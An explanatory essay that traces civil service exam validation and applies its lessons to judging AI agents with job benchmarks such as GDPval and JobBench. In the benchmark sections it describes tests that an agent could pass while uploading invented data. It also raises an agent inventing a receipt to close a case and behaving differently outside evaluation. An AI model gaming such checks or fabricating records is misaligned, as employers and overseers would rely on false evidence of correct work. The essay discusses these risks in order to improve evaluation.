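# What a century of civil service exam validation teaches about evaluating AI for jobs

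## Civil service examinations and the terms of test validation

A civil service examination is a test that a government uses to choose its permanent officials. Imperial China held such examinations for more than a thousand years, and Britain and the United States adopted the idea in the nineteenth century to end appointment by patronage. Test validation means checking whether the scores justify the decisions based on them, or roughly, whether people who do well on the examination go on to do well in the job. Psychologists have worked on this for about a century. Companies and governments now face the same problem with artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which tend to have many test scores but much less of a record at work.

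### From patronage to examinations

In an 1854 report to the British government, Stafford Northcote and Charles Trevelyan complained that public offices attracted the idle and the incapable. They recommended that a central board choose recruits by open competition, with a literary examination at university level for the higher posts. Britain created a Civil Service Commission the next year and made open competition the rule for most departments in 1870.

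Under the American spoils system, the winning party gave federal jobs to its supporters. In July 1881, a man fatally shot President James Garfield, believing that his own campaign work had earned him a diplomatic post. Peters, in *Restoring Merit With the Right Civil Service Exam*, traces the Pendleton Act of 1883 to that killing. (Peters advises the Office of Personnel Management, or OPM, which oversees federal hiring today.) The Act set up a Civil Service Commission and required open, competitive examinations that were "practical in character" and related to fitness for the post. It therefore called for a test of the job, whereas Northcote and Trevelyan had wanted a test of general education. The Commission soon moved towards the British view and began writing general intelligence tests, according to the history in the Justice Department's *Motion to Terminate the Consent Decree* (2025).

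Early examiners largely assumed that people with high marks would make good officials. In the 1910s American psychologists began to compare test scores with measures or ratings of how well salesmen and streetcar drivers did their jobs, and by the early 1930s textbooks presented that comparison as the way to show that a test worked. The Commission opened a research section in the early 1920s.

In 1955 the Civil Service Commission introduced the Federal Service Entrance Examination (FSEE), a single test for college graduates entering the service. Roughly 150,000 people a year took it for about 10,000 jobs. The Professional and Administrative Career Examination (PACE) replaced it in 1974. The fullest description of PACE is in *Employment Examinations* (1979), a General Accounting Office audit for Congress. PACE used one written test for 118 occupations, including customs inspector, tax collector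 and outdoor recreation specialist. The test covered five abilities (deduction, induction, judgment, number and verbal comprehension) and had no questions about the knowledge any particular job required.

A candidate needed 70 points to pass. Veterans got 5 or 10 extra points, and for graduates with outstanding grades OPM averaged the score with 100. It then listed everyone who had passed in order of score, and an agency with a vacancy had to choose from the top three available names. In practice, a candidate with less than 90 had little hope of being hired. In fiscal year 1978 about 135,000 people took the test, 76,907 passed and 7,587 got jobs. Those 7,587 made up only 5 per cent of the year's competitive hires. For most of the others, an examiner had only rated the application form.

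### Predictor, criterion and the three kinds of evidence

In a validation study, the predictor is the measure taken before the hiring decision, here the PACE score, and the criterion is the later outcome it should forecast. The Commission's psychologists used four criteria for PACE: a test of job knowledge, a work sample (claims examiners had to decide a standard claim), supervisors' ratings and supervisors' rankings. Each is a proxy for good work and may measure it badly. Among customs inspectors, PACE scores correlated with the knowledge test and the work sample but not with supervisors' judgments. The researchers' explanation was that supervisors had too little chance to watch their inspectors. They may have been right, but researchers who discard the criteria that don't correlate with a test will rarely identify a bad test.

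A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together, from -1, where one falls exactly as the other rises, through 0 to 1. The validity coefficient is the correlation between predictor and criterion. Peters puts it at about 0.20 for college grades as a predictor of job performance, so graduates whose grades are one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) above average should perform, on average, about a fifth of a standard deviation above average at work. Squaring the coefficient gives the share of the variation in performance associated with grades, which is about 4 per cent. A coefficient can also be low because the people studied are too similar. By the time researchers test a group of employees, the weakest may have left and the strongest may have been promoted, which weakens any correlation among those who remain. Psychologists call this range restriction. The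 PACE researchers looked for it in their samples and found none.

Reliability is how consistent a score is, meaning whether the same candidate would get much the same result on another day or from another examiner. GAO had complained in 1974 that the examiners who rated application forms were not consistent enough. In the standard theory, reliability limits prediction because a predictor's correlation with any criterion cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. Ratings with a reliability of 0.49, for example, cannot correlate above 0.70 with anything. But a reliable score does not necessarily predict job performance. A tape measure gives highly reliable heights, yet height does not indicate who can decide a pension claim.

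In 1978 four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which let employers defend a test with any of three kinds of evidence. One kind, content evidence, shows that the tasks in the test represent those of the job. GAO's example is a typing test for typists.

Criterion-related evidence shows that test scores correlate with a criterion, as when claims examiners with higher PACE scores also did better on the sample claim. A study is concurrent if researchers test people already in the job, and predictive if they test applicants, hire without regard to the scores and measure performance later. All the PACE studies were concurrent. OPM held that the law required it to hire in order of merit, so it could not ignore scores for the sake of research. GAO pointed out that OPM was assuming the test already ranked people by merit, which the research was meant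 to check.

Construct evidence shows that a score reflects the ability it is named after rather than a different one. William Burns, who directed personnel research at the utility Pacific Gas and Electric, objected that PACE tested number and deduction only through complicated verbal puzzles. If so, a low "number" score might have reflected poor reading. An evaluator could check whether candidates who did badly on that part did well on plain arithmetic. An employer who relies on construct evidence also has to show that the ability matters in the job.

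The Guidelines treated these as separate strategies, and OPM chose the construct strategy for PACE. Theorists, notably Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, have since persuaded the profession to treat all three as evidence in a single argument that a score supports a particular use. Validity now means the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of a test score, so the same test can be valid for one use and not for another. The Commission built PACE to hire beginners, for example, but some agencies also used it to choose experienced staff for promotion. OPM's evidence on entry-level hiring did not support this second use, and the plaintiffs' lawyers noted in LDF's *Background Memorandum Regarding the Settlement of the PACE Case* (1981) that OPM did not even contend that the test suited that purpose.

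### The case against PACE and the case for it

The NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund (LDF) was one of five civil rights organisations whose lawyers challenged PACE in court. Their case began with adverse impact, a substantially lower rate of selection for one race, sex or ethnic group than for another. As a rule of thumb, enforcement agencies treat a rate below 80 per cent of the most successful group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. An employer who appoints 50 of 100 white candidates and 40 of 100 Black candidates is exactly at the threshold and passes.

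In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer whose test has adverse impact must show that the test relates to job performance. Congress applied the same law to federal agencies a year later. An employer that shows job-relatedness can still lose if the plaintiffs identify another method that would work as well and exclude fewer people. In 1975, a federal appeals court found that the FSEE had a substantial adverse effect by race and that the Commission had not shown it to be valid. By then, the Commission had already replaced the exam with PACE.

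In January 1979 Angel Luevano and other applicants sued over PACE. His lawyers wrote that he had failed the test. Luevano disputes this: he told Payton (2025), in *Luévano Consent Decree determined in 1981 written civil service test unfair*, that he scored 80, a pass, and that no agency ever got his name. On either account the test kept him out. The lawyers assembled these figures from OPM's data for 1978, with the extra points for veterans and outstanding graduates included:

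| Group | Took PACE | Scored 70 or more | Scored 90 or more | Rate at 90, as a share of the white rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 45,539 | 46.9% | 13.2% | 100% |
| Black | 6,488 | 14.5% | 0.6% | 5% |
| Hispanic | 2,694 | 19.2% | 2.6% | 19% |

The 80 per cent rule applies to appointments by every route into a job, but these results come from one test. GAO could not do the full calculation because OPM kept no record of applicants' race, and GAO left the legal verdict to the courts. GAO also matched its own sample of people who took PACE in 1976 to Social Security files and found an even wider gap at the top of the scale, where 16 per cent of white candidates scored 90 or above, compared with 0.2 per cent of Black candidates.

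The plaintiffs made four main arguments. First, OPM had analysed only 27 of the 118 jobs in detail and compared scores with performance in only four (GAO counted three), which they considered far too little evidence for a construct argument. Second, OPM ranked a candidate with 91 above one with 90 without proof that the first would do better work. Third, it had never checked whether a given score predicted the same later performance for Black and Hispanic candidates as for white ones. Fourth, it had not looked hard for alternatives. The lawyers added that OPM's own job analyses had listed abilities that PACE left out, such as dealing properly with people. Burns summed up the general complaint: PACE "chooses the best general test-takers, not necessarily the best workers for specific jobs".

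The government's case was stronger than this may suggest. OPM's researchers had reviewed 126 earlier studies of similar jobs, and in almost all of them the ability in question significantly predicted performance. In their own studies, employees who had entered by PACE or the FSEE did better on every measure than those who had entered by other routes, and the difference was statistically significant in 10 of 12 comparisons. The supervisors' ratings are stronger evidence than the written tests of job knowledge, because people who entered through a written test might be expected to do well on another one. In those ratings, claims examiners who had entered by test stood on average at the 55th percentile, and the others at the 42nd. OPM estimated that PACE was worth about $500 million a year in extra productivity, though the plausible range ran from $53 million to $1.2 billion and the estimate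 assumed that agencies hired strictly in order of score.

OPM attributed the gap between groups to unequal schooling, which it said the test merely revealed. It also maintained that research since about 1972 had discredited the idea that valid tests predict less well for minorities. GAO's reading of the literature largely supported OPM on that point, but GAO faulted OPM for not recording race in its PACE studies, which made it impossible to tell whether PACE itself predicted less well for minorities.

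GAO took a middle position. It thought the construct strategy was appropriate and said the evidence would have been "very persuasive" for a test that mattered less or excluded fewer Black applicants. For PACE, it wanted OPM to meet every professional standard fully. No court ever ruled on whether PACE was valid.

### Forty-four years under a decree

The two sides settled in January 1981, eleven days before the Reagan administration took office, and the court gave final approval to their consent decree that November. OPM admitted no violation. It agreed to phase out PACE over three years and to develop replacements that would test candidates validly without adverse impact on Black or Hispanic applicants. In the meantime, agencies could hire through two special programmes. The Outstanding Scholar programme let them appoint graduates without competition if they had a grade average of 3.5 or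 were in the top tenth of their class. The other gave preference to applicants who spoke Spanish or knew Hispanic culture. OPM abolished PACE in August 1982, before the three-year phase-out was complete, and GAO (1984) found that it still had no replacement examinations more than two years later.

The decree's two aims conflicted. OPM developed six new examinations in the first decade. Its studies rated all six as having good validity, but the most predictive ones also had the greatest adverse impact, according to a Justice Department account that draws on work by the public administration scholars Carolyn Ban and Patricia Ingraham.

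In 1990 OPM introduced Administrative Careers With America (ACWA), which combined a written test of reasoning with questions about the candidate's life and experience. Agencies avoided it. GAO's *Federal Hiring* (1994) reports that officials said it took too long, since they could spend weeks contacting candidates and checking résumés. They also feared that any written test would end up in court as PACE had. In November 1994 OPM stopped relying on the written test as the single method and abolished the central lists of candidates. It kept an ACWA form of about 156 multiple-choice questions on which applicants rated themselves, though entry-level applicants have little experience to rate. The Merit Systems Protection Board, a federal watchdog, judged that the form predicted performance far less well than the written test.

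The Outstanding Scholar program, meant as a stopgap, supplied between a third and nearly half of the hires into former PACE jobs each year from 1993 to 1997. It did little for the African American and Hispanic applicants at the center of the lawsuit. In 1997, one in ten of its hires was African American and one in fourteen was Hispanic (Saldarini, 2000, *Special hiring programs should be scrapped, MSPB says*).

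In March 2025 the Justice Department asked the court to end the decree, arguing that it was unworkable and sorted applicants by race in a way the Supreme Court no longer allows. In July the two sides filed a *Joint Motion for Relief Pursuant to Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 60(b)(5)* (2025), agreeing that the decree had already expired by its own terms. On August 1 the judge granted the joint motion, dismissed the case and denied the government's earlier motion as moot without ruling on either argument, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Luevano v. Ezell*. Luevano told Payton that he had agreed because he did not want to "make bad law". He credits the decree with bringing very large numbers of women and minorities into federal jobs.

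OPM has since barred agencies from ranking candidates by self-assessment, and it retired ACWA in February 2026. Kupor (2026), OPM's director, calls ACWA "a watered-down PACE" in *Sunsetting Luevano One Test at a Time*. OPM's testing platform, USA Hire, has test batteries for more than 400 occupational series, and the number of assessments it issued rose from about 26,000 in June 2025 to about 262,000 in June 2026. Also in June 2026, the Justice Department's legal counsel concluded that employers' liability for adverse impact, as enforcement agencies have long understood it, is unconstitutional. Peters describes the new batteries as validated, but he gives only counts of tests issued and no figures on how the people hired through them performed.

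### Benchmarks, agents and jobs

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools such as files, browsers and programs. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. For example, a benchmark might contain several hundred faults in real software, with an automatic check on each attempted repair. A company that reads a benchmark score and then lets an agent handle its customers' refunds is treating the score as a predictor, even if it hasn't chosen a criterion. The criterion could be the share of refunds that an experienced clerk would have decided the same way, or the number of payments the agent made without authority. A score that predicts the first may not predict the second.

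Burns's objection to PACE applies almost unchanged to a general AI benchmark. So does OPM's reply, that many jobs draw on the same few abilities and a good general test can therefore predict performance in jobs nobody has studied. Evidence is needed to decide which of them is right about a given agent in a given job. Companies buying AI are freer to gather it than OPM said it was, because no merit law obliges them to take the highest scorer. They can give high- and low-scoring systems the same supervised trial work and check whether the scores predict the results.

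## Does the test sample the job? Job analysis and test content

A company planning a supervised trial first has to decide what work to include. Personnel psychologists decide this through content validation, in which they build a test from a description of the job and check that the two match. Content validation requires people who know the job well but no performance data, so an employer can do it before hiring anybody.

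### From a list of tasks to a test

Content validation starts with a job analysis. An analyst watches and interviews people who do the job, collects samples of their work and lists their tasks. Each task should be something an observer could see, such as "decides whether a claimant qualifies" rather than "shows good judgment". Experienced staff then rate how often each task comes up and how much it matters. The table below gives invented ratings, from 1 to 5, for the tasks of an official who handles pension claims. The last column shows each task's share of the test, which is proportional to the product of its two ratings.

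| Task | Frequency | Importance | Share of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that a claim is complete | 5 | 3 | 29% |
| Decide whether the claimant qualifies | 4 | 5 | 38% |
| Explain a refusal in writing | 3 | 4 | 23% |
| Refer a suspected fraud | 1 | 5 | 10% |

Multiplying the ratings is only a convention, and it gives little weight to rare emergencies. Here a candidate could miss every question on fraud and still score 90 out of 100. If a single mistake on a task would do serious harm, giving that task its own pass mark is safer.

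Next, the analyst links each task to the knowledge and skills it requires. Deciding a claim, for example, takes knowledge of the eligibility rules and the ability to find a missing contribution in a long file. The test should leave out any knowledge or skill that no important task requires. It should also leave out anything new staff learn in their first weeks, because testing it would turn away people who would soon have been competent. The weights and links make up the test plan, which sets how many points each task gets and what form the questions take. If the test is meant to show whether candidates can explain a refusal, the plan should include writing a letter. A multiple-choice question about letters would cover the topic without testing whether candidates can write one.

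Finally, a panel of experts judges the items one at a time. In 1975 Charles Lawshe, an American industrial psychologist, proposed a simple way to count their votes. Each expert marks the skill or knowledge in an item as essential to the job, useful but not essential, or not necessary. If n of N experts say "essential", the content validity ratio is

CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

If 8 of 10 experts say "essential", the ratio is (8 − 5)/5 = 0.6. It is 1 if everyone says "essential", 0 if exactly half do and −1 if nobody does.

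With ten experts, a ratio of 0.6 is borderline. It means that eight of them said "essential", and if each had tossed a coin, eight or more would have said so about 5.5 per cent of the time. Nine or more would have done so only about 1 per cent of the time. With 40 experts, the same ratio means 32 votes, which chance would almost never produce. The ratio measures whether each item belongs in the test, not whether something is missing. Experts could approve all fifty questions in a test of eligibility rules that has no letter-writing task, even if the job requires writing letters. The test plan is meant to catch such omissions.

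Analysts can usually start from the Occupational Information Network (O*NET), a US Department of Labor database that lists the duties of about a thousand occupations and rates how much various activities matter in each. It helps them find tasks they might otherwise forget. But O*NET describes occupations nationally, and the same job title can cover quite different work in two offices, so people who know the particular job still have to provide the ratings.

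### The legal standard and its uncertain future

The Uniform Guidelines of 1978 let employers use this procedure to defend a test with adverse impact. The Code of Federal Regulations (2000) sets out the standard. The employer needs a job analysis that covers the important work behaviours, their relative importance and any products of the work. The test should be a representative sample of those behaviours or products. Testing one behaviour is enough if nobody could do the job without it. Otherwise, the test should cover most of the important parts of the job. Its setting and difficulty should be close to those of the work, and the less the test resembles the work, the more the employer needs other evidence.

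The Guidelines do not allow employers to rely solely or mainly on content evidence for tests of intelligence, aptitude, personality, common sense, judgment, leadership or spatial ability. Experts can see that a typing test contains typing, but when they say a verbal puzzle tests judgment, they are guessing at how the candidate thinks. PACE was meant to measure abilities of this kind, so content evidence could not have been the main support for using it, however many experts had approved the questions.

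An employer may rank the people who pass only if the job analysis or other evidence also shows that a higher score is likely to mean better work. A typing test might meet that condition up to some speed. Above that speed, faster typists may get no more done because they have to wait for dictation.

In *Guardians Ass'n v. Civil Service Commission* (1980), organisations of Black and Hispanic police officers and eight applicants challenged the test that New York City used to select its police. The trial judge found that the test discriminated unjustifiably. On appeal, the Second Circuit declined to apply the Guidelines rigidly and took what it called a "functional" approach, according to *Validation requirements for civil service test* (2011), a summary on a blog about public personnel law. The court asked for a suitable job analysis, reasonably competent test-writers, content related to the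 job and a scoring system that selects the people better able to do it.

The court also required the test's content to represent the job, not just relate to it. Questions about traffic law are related to police work, but a test made up only of such questions would not represent police work. The court acknowledged that the city had made extensive efforts to build a valid test, but the city lost, mainly because it had not shown that small differences in score justified appointing people in rank order.

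Federal agencies are now dismantling the Guidelines. In its June 2026 opinion against adverse-impact liability, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Office of Legal Counsel also declared the validation rules unlawful. Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. The office's lawyers counted 19 "essential" items that an employer had to document for content evidence, 34 for criterion-related evidence and 25 for construct evidence. They argued that an employer should only have to show that a test rationally serves a valid business purpose, and that tests should be presumed job-related.

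OPM responded with an interim rule that removed the Guidelines from the federal hiring regulations but kept the requirement that hiring practices rest on a sound job analysis. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that the rule took effect on July 31. Crowell's *OFCCP Completes Overhaul of Federal Contractor Compliance Framework* reports that the Labor Department rescinded a block of rules for federal contractors, effective October 26. The rescinded rules included the department's copy of the Guidelines, according to HR Daily Advisor.

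That leaves the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII against private employers. The National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported that in July the agency planned to issue a final rescission in November 2026, effective in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* has since reported that the proposal went to the White House for review. No final rule seems to have appeared by early December, so the EEOC's version is apparently still in effect.

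Rescission would not repeal the statute. Private plaintiffs could still sue, as the National Law Review points out, and employers would have to defend their tests without an officially approved method. Courts may well keep using the Guidelines' principles. SIOP, the professional society for psychologists who develop these tests, opposes rescission partly because it expects more legal challenges and less certainty in defending against them. SIOP's members earn part of their living from validation, though law firms that advise employers have also told their clients to keep their validation records. The dispute is about what employers must prove in court. The Justice Department argues that the rules are burdensome and push employers to consider race, which leaves open whether tests built from a job analysis choose better workers.

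### Which work do AI benchmarks sample?

These rules apply to job applicants, so they do not govern the choice of an AI agent. But a buyer still needs to know whether a benchmark tests the work the job involves. Some designers have begun to build benchmarks from occupations, much as a job analyst would.

The best known is GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025. OpenAI chose 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product, favouring occupations with high total wages and mostly digital work. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and calls for a finished product such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. Other professionals compare the model's product with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and say which they prefer.

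At launch, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Judges rated 47.6 per cent of its products as good as the expert's or better, according to an OpenAI figure quoted in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026). By May 2026 the top scores were above 70, and *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) described the benchmark as approaching saturation. Several stronger models have come out since, so the best score is presumably higher now.

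GDPval meets some of the old requirements well. The tasks call for realistic work products, and people who know the occupation write the tasks and judge the results. It is much weaker as a sample of any one job. The public set has 220 tasks, or five per occupation, and five tasks cannot represent a year of an accountant's work. OpenAI also chose occupations by their economic weight, which is reasonable for a benchmark about the economy, but an employer choosing an agent for one role would weight the tasks by how often they occur and how much they matter in that role.

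Li and colleagues chose their tasks differently, starting from a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated whether they would like an AI agent to take over each O*NET duty in their own occupation. From this they selected 35 occupations and built JobBench's 130 tasks. The reporting tasks in the two benchmarks are quite different. In the GDPval task, the agent edits an article from sources that someone else has assembled. In the JobBench task, it compares water-quality records across several years, works out which limits were exceeded and where, and prepares a set of editorial materials. Both tasks are journalism, but an agent could do the first well and still be useless for the second.

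The best agent in Li and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 45.9 on the harder half of JobBench. JobBench and GDPval differ in marking as well as tasks, so the gap between their scores doesn't by itself show that GDPval's tasks are too easy. JobBench gives an agent credit for a line of reasoning only if the agent passes every check along the way, while GDPval's judges choose the better product.

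JobBench also has a problem with its content. Before accepting a task, Li and colleagues ran several agents on it and kept it only if the agents had collectively passed more than 90 per cent of the marking points. This is a sensible way to catch broken tasks, but it also removes any duty that no agent can yet perform, and an employer would particularly want to know about those duties.

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) collected 43 agent benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks and sampled 10,288 of them. A language model then matched the sampled tasks to O*NET's job families and work activities. Two people checked 90 of the matches, and agreement was about 90 per cent.

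The tasks turned out to be heavily concentrated in the "computer and mathematical" field, mainly programming, which accounts for 7.6 per cent of US employment. Other fields do most of their work on computers and hardly appear:

| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

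The benchmarks also cover skills unevenly. Getting information and working with computers dominate, while dealing with other people is largely absent even though it is part of most jobs. The plaintiffs in the PACE case had complained of the same omission in that exam. Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance in the benchmarks to designers favouring work that is easy to describe and whose results are easy to check.

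Programming may be a special case, because an agent that writes software can use it to do work in many other fields. A programming benchmark may therefore indicate something about an agent's ability in those fields too, which is essentially how OPM defended PACE. Wang and colleagues grant part of this argument, but they say that general programming tasks miss much of what is particular to other kinds of work. Counting tasks cannot settle the question; someone would have to check whether agents with higher programming scores also do better legal or managerial work.

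Not every benchmark needs to match the labour market, either. A company that needs a programming agent does not need a benchmark that covers nursing. Uneven coverage of occupations matters more for broad claims, such as that agents can now do office work. It also matters to buyers in neglected fields, who are unlikely to find a suitable existing benchmark.

Wang and colleagues found that GDPval had the broadest coverage of the 43 benchmarks they measured, at 47.8 per cent of work domains (tied with GAIA) and 58.5 per cent of skills. Every domain percentage they list is a multiple of 1/23, and their classification has 23 job families, so the 47.8 per cent appears to mean that at least one GDPval task fell into each of 11 families. On that reading, a family with one task counts as much as a family with fifty, and the figure doesn't measure how well the tasks represent the work in each family.

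### What the marking checks

A test can include the right work but score the wrong part of it. Hua and colleagues propose that every benchmark for office and professional work come with a one-page record with four fields: the kind of work represented, the conditions, what the work should leave behind for the next person, and what the score checks. For the first field, they condensed O*NET's task statements into 18 activities that recur across occupations, such as analysis and record-keeping. They illustrate the record with a task from APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, in which an agent must upload a list of users to cloud storage.

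| Field | Entry for the upload task |
|---|---|
| Represented activity | Carrying out a procedure and keeping records |
| Tested setting | The agent has the user list, login details and a simulated cloud service. It starts from a reported issue and stops before the software goes live. |
| Required work product | A working script, and a stored file whose rows match the user list |
| Evaluated result | Six automatic tests check that the script runs and puts a non-empty file in the right place |

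None of the six tests compares the stored rows with the original list, so a script could upload invented users and get full marks. Hua and colleagues confirmed this with three altered scripts that passed all six tests, then showed that one extra check would fail all three. An examiner would make the same mistake by marking the sample pension claims only on whether each file contained a letter.

They then audited all 25 public tasks in the same category of APEX-SWE, with two of them coding the tests independently. In 13 of the 25, an agent could alter established data from the source and still pass every test. The audit covered only one category of one benchmark, and it examined the tests rather than agents' submissions, so it doesn't show that agents do this in practice. But it does show that a pass on those 13 tasks is no evidence that the data are right, although an employer would probably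 assume that it is.

Hua and colleagues classify unchecked requirements by where they come from. If the task materials or the benchmark's own claims state the requirement, they call the missing check an "evaluation gap", and the designers should either add the check or claim less. The upload task has such a gap because its instructions say to upload that particular list. If the requirement comes only from the wider workflow, they call it a "scope boundary", which is not a fault in the benchmark. For example, a GDPval task about managing a grant leaves out sign-off and archiving. The score remains sound for the work that GDPval claims to cover, but a company that wants an agent to run the whole process will have to test those steps itself.

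This distinction is more useful than a general complaint that benchmarks are unrealistic, because every test leaves something out, even a good civil service examination. Once the record is filled in, a buyer can compare the last two fields line by line with its own job analysis to see which duties still need a test.

### From a good test to good work

A company can properly analyse the role, weight the tasks, get a ratio of 1 from its experts on every item and check the whole of each work product, and still not know whether agents with high scores will do good work. The experts could have reached the same verdict before any agent took the test, so their agreement cannot be evidence of how agents perform afterwards.

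In human hiring, tests that closely resemble the job have a fair record of predicting performance, which gives some reason for optimism. This may be partly because a person who can decide a sample claim can usually do much else the job requires, such as noticing that a document belongs in somebody else's file. Job analysts seldom list such abilities because almost every candidate has them. Assuming the same of an AI agent would be risky, so an analyst writing a test for one should list many duties that would seem too obvious to mention for a human clerk.

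Conduct is even harder to sample. A job analysis mostly records what people are supposed to do. It will list "issues refunds" but probably not "does not invent a receipt to close a difficult case", and few experts would think to propose that as a test item. An evaluator can add situations where such misconduct is possible, and can vary the instructions, deadlines and access the agent works under. The agent may still behave differently on the job, with real deadlines and customers.

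A higher score may also not mean better work, which is the problem that defeated New York's police test. If one agent scores 85 and another 75, a buyer will naturally choose the first. Content evidence can show that both scores come from relevant tasks, but whether the ten points mean fewer wrong refunds depends on how well the scores match a record of actual work.

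## Do exam scores predict job performance? Validation studies on people

To find out whether ten extra points mean better work, personnel psychologists compare people's test scores with a record of how they do the job. They have been doing this since the first decade of the twentieth century, and have found that, on average, people with higher scores do better work. The raw correlations almost certainly understate the strength of this relationship, and psychologists still disagree about how far to adjust them.

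### Testing applicants or testing employees

A predictive study is most informative when the employer ignores applicants' scores in hiring, because researchers can then see how low scorers perform on the job. Few employers agree to this. Most hire the applicants who scored well, so researchers learn little about how the others would have performed.

A concurrent study is quicker, since employees can take the test in the same month that their supervisors rate them. About 80 per cent of the studies in the main research summaries are concurrent, according to *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). But employees already have the job, so they may not try as hard on the test as applicants would, and they have less reason to fake their answers to a personality questionnaire. They have also had time to learn the work, so a high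 score may partly reflect that experience.

One study is rarely enough, whatever its design. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, put the usual sample at 40 to 70 employees. If 50 employees yield a correlation of 0.25, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about -0.03 to 0.49, so the test could be useless or excellent. For decades psychologists saw results vary this much and concluded that the same test really did work in one office and fail in the next. In the late 1970s Schmidt and Hunter showed that most of the variation came from chance and poor measurement. They and others then began to combine the studies statistically, a method called meta-analysis.

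### The two corrections

Pooling removes much of the chance error, but two other problems push nearly every correlation down. The first is unreliable ratings. Most studies use a supervisor's rating as the criterion, and two supervisors who rate the same employee often disagree. Sackett and colleagues cite average correlations between raters of 0.61 for non-managerial jobs and 0.46 for managers. Part of any rating therefore reflects who gave it, and this noise weakens the correlation even if the test is good. The correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability:

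r₁ = r / √(reliability)

With an observed correlation of 0.25 and a reliability of 0.60, the result is 0.25/0.775, or 0.32.

The test is unreliable too, but psychologists don't correct for that when they estimate its value for hiring. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) explains that an employer has to use the actual, imperfect scores, so correcting for their errors would overstate how accurate the test is in practice. However, the employer wants to predict performance itself, not one supervisor's opinion of it.

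This correction is awkward because it raises the correlation more when the ratings are less reliable. If the reliability were 0.46, the same correlation of 0.25 would become 0.37. Sackett and colleagues therefore point out that the higher of two credible reliability estimates is the more cautious choice. They also insist on measuring reliability by agreement between raters. A supervisor who likes an employee may mark that person up on every question, which makes the form highly consistent but not accurate.

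The second problem is range restriction, which arises when employees' scores vary less than applicants' scores did. The correction uses U, the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of employees' scores:

r₂ = U r₁ / √(1 + r₁²(U² − 1))

If U is 1.5, the correlation in the example becomes (1.5 × 0.323)/√(1 + 0.323² × 1.25), or 0.46. The two corrections nearly double the original 0.25 without any new data. This version of the formula applies where the employer hired on the test alone, which is rare. Other versions handle less direct selection, but they also need a sound estimate of how much the spread of scores has narrowed.

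Researchers seldom know the ratio of the spread of applicants' test scores to that of employees' scores for every study, so they have usually applied the average ratio from the few studies that report it. An invented example shows how this can overstate validity. Suppose ten studies examine a test whose true validity is 0.32. Eight are concurrent, with employees whose scores vary as much as applicants' do, and after correction for unreliable ratings they give 0.32. The other two are predictive, with a ratio of 1.5, and give only 0.22. The average of all ten is 0.30, which is slightly too low. If a researcher applies the ratio of 1.5 to that average, it rises to 0.43, about a third too high.

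### The estimates of 1998 and 2022

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, concluded that psychologists had been making roughly this mistake for decades. Researchers can get applicants' standard deviations only from predictive studies, where restriction can be severe. They had applied the ratios from those studies to collections of mostly concurrent studies.

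Their main target was Schmidt and Hunter's summary, which had more than 6,500 citations. The table compares the two groups of estimates. The last column gives the range that should contain the true validity in the middle 80 per cent of settings.

| Predictor | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues | Middle 80% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 |
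| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.57 |
| Scored life history | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 to 0.50 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.45 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.49 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | -0.01 to 0.39 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | -0.07 to 0.21 |

In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers on a fixed scale. A scored life history is a questionnaire about past experience, with each answer weighted by how well it predicted performance in an earlier group. Cognitive ability tests measure general reasoning and learning, as PACE was meant to do.

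The ranges matter as much as the averages. Structured interviews predict performance best on average, but at the bottom of their range they predict it less well than a typical cognitive test. A cautious employer might prefer the life-history questionnaire, which has a slightly lower average but a much higher low end. Some of the spread comes from how well employers carry out the method, since one company may train its interviewers carefully while another just reads out a list of questions. Some also comes from differences in what supervisors count as good performance, and the studies often don't report those criteria.

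Range restriction does not explain every fall in the table. Schmidt and Hunter noted that they could not correct the work sample and job knowledge test figures for range restriction, so the drop for work samples, from 0.54 to 0.33, presumably comes from newer data. The dispute is mostly about cognitive tests, where the correction was large and the estimate had guided hiring advice for a generation.

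The correlation between cognitive test scores and job performance is lower still in recent studies. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) pools 153 samples from this century, totaling 40,740 people, and reports an average correlation of 0.16 as observed and 0.22 after correction.

### The dispute over cognitive tests

The older figure of 0.51 comes from a US Department of Labor collection that covered more than 32,000 employees in 515 jobs. Cucina and Hayes report in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* that Hunter found the standard deviation of employees' scores to be only 0.67 times that of the whole workforce. The workforce's standard deviation was therefore about 1.5 times the employees'.

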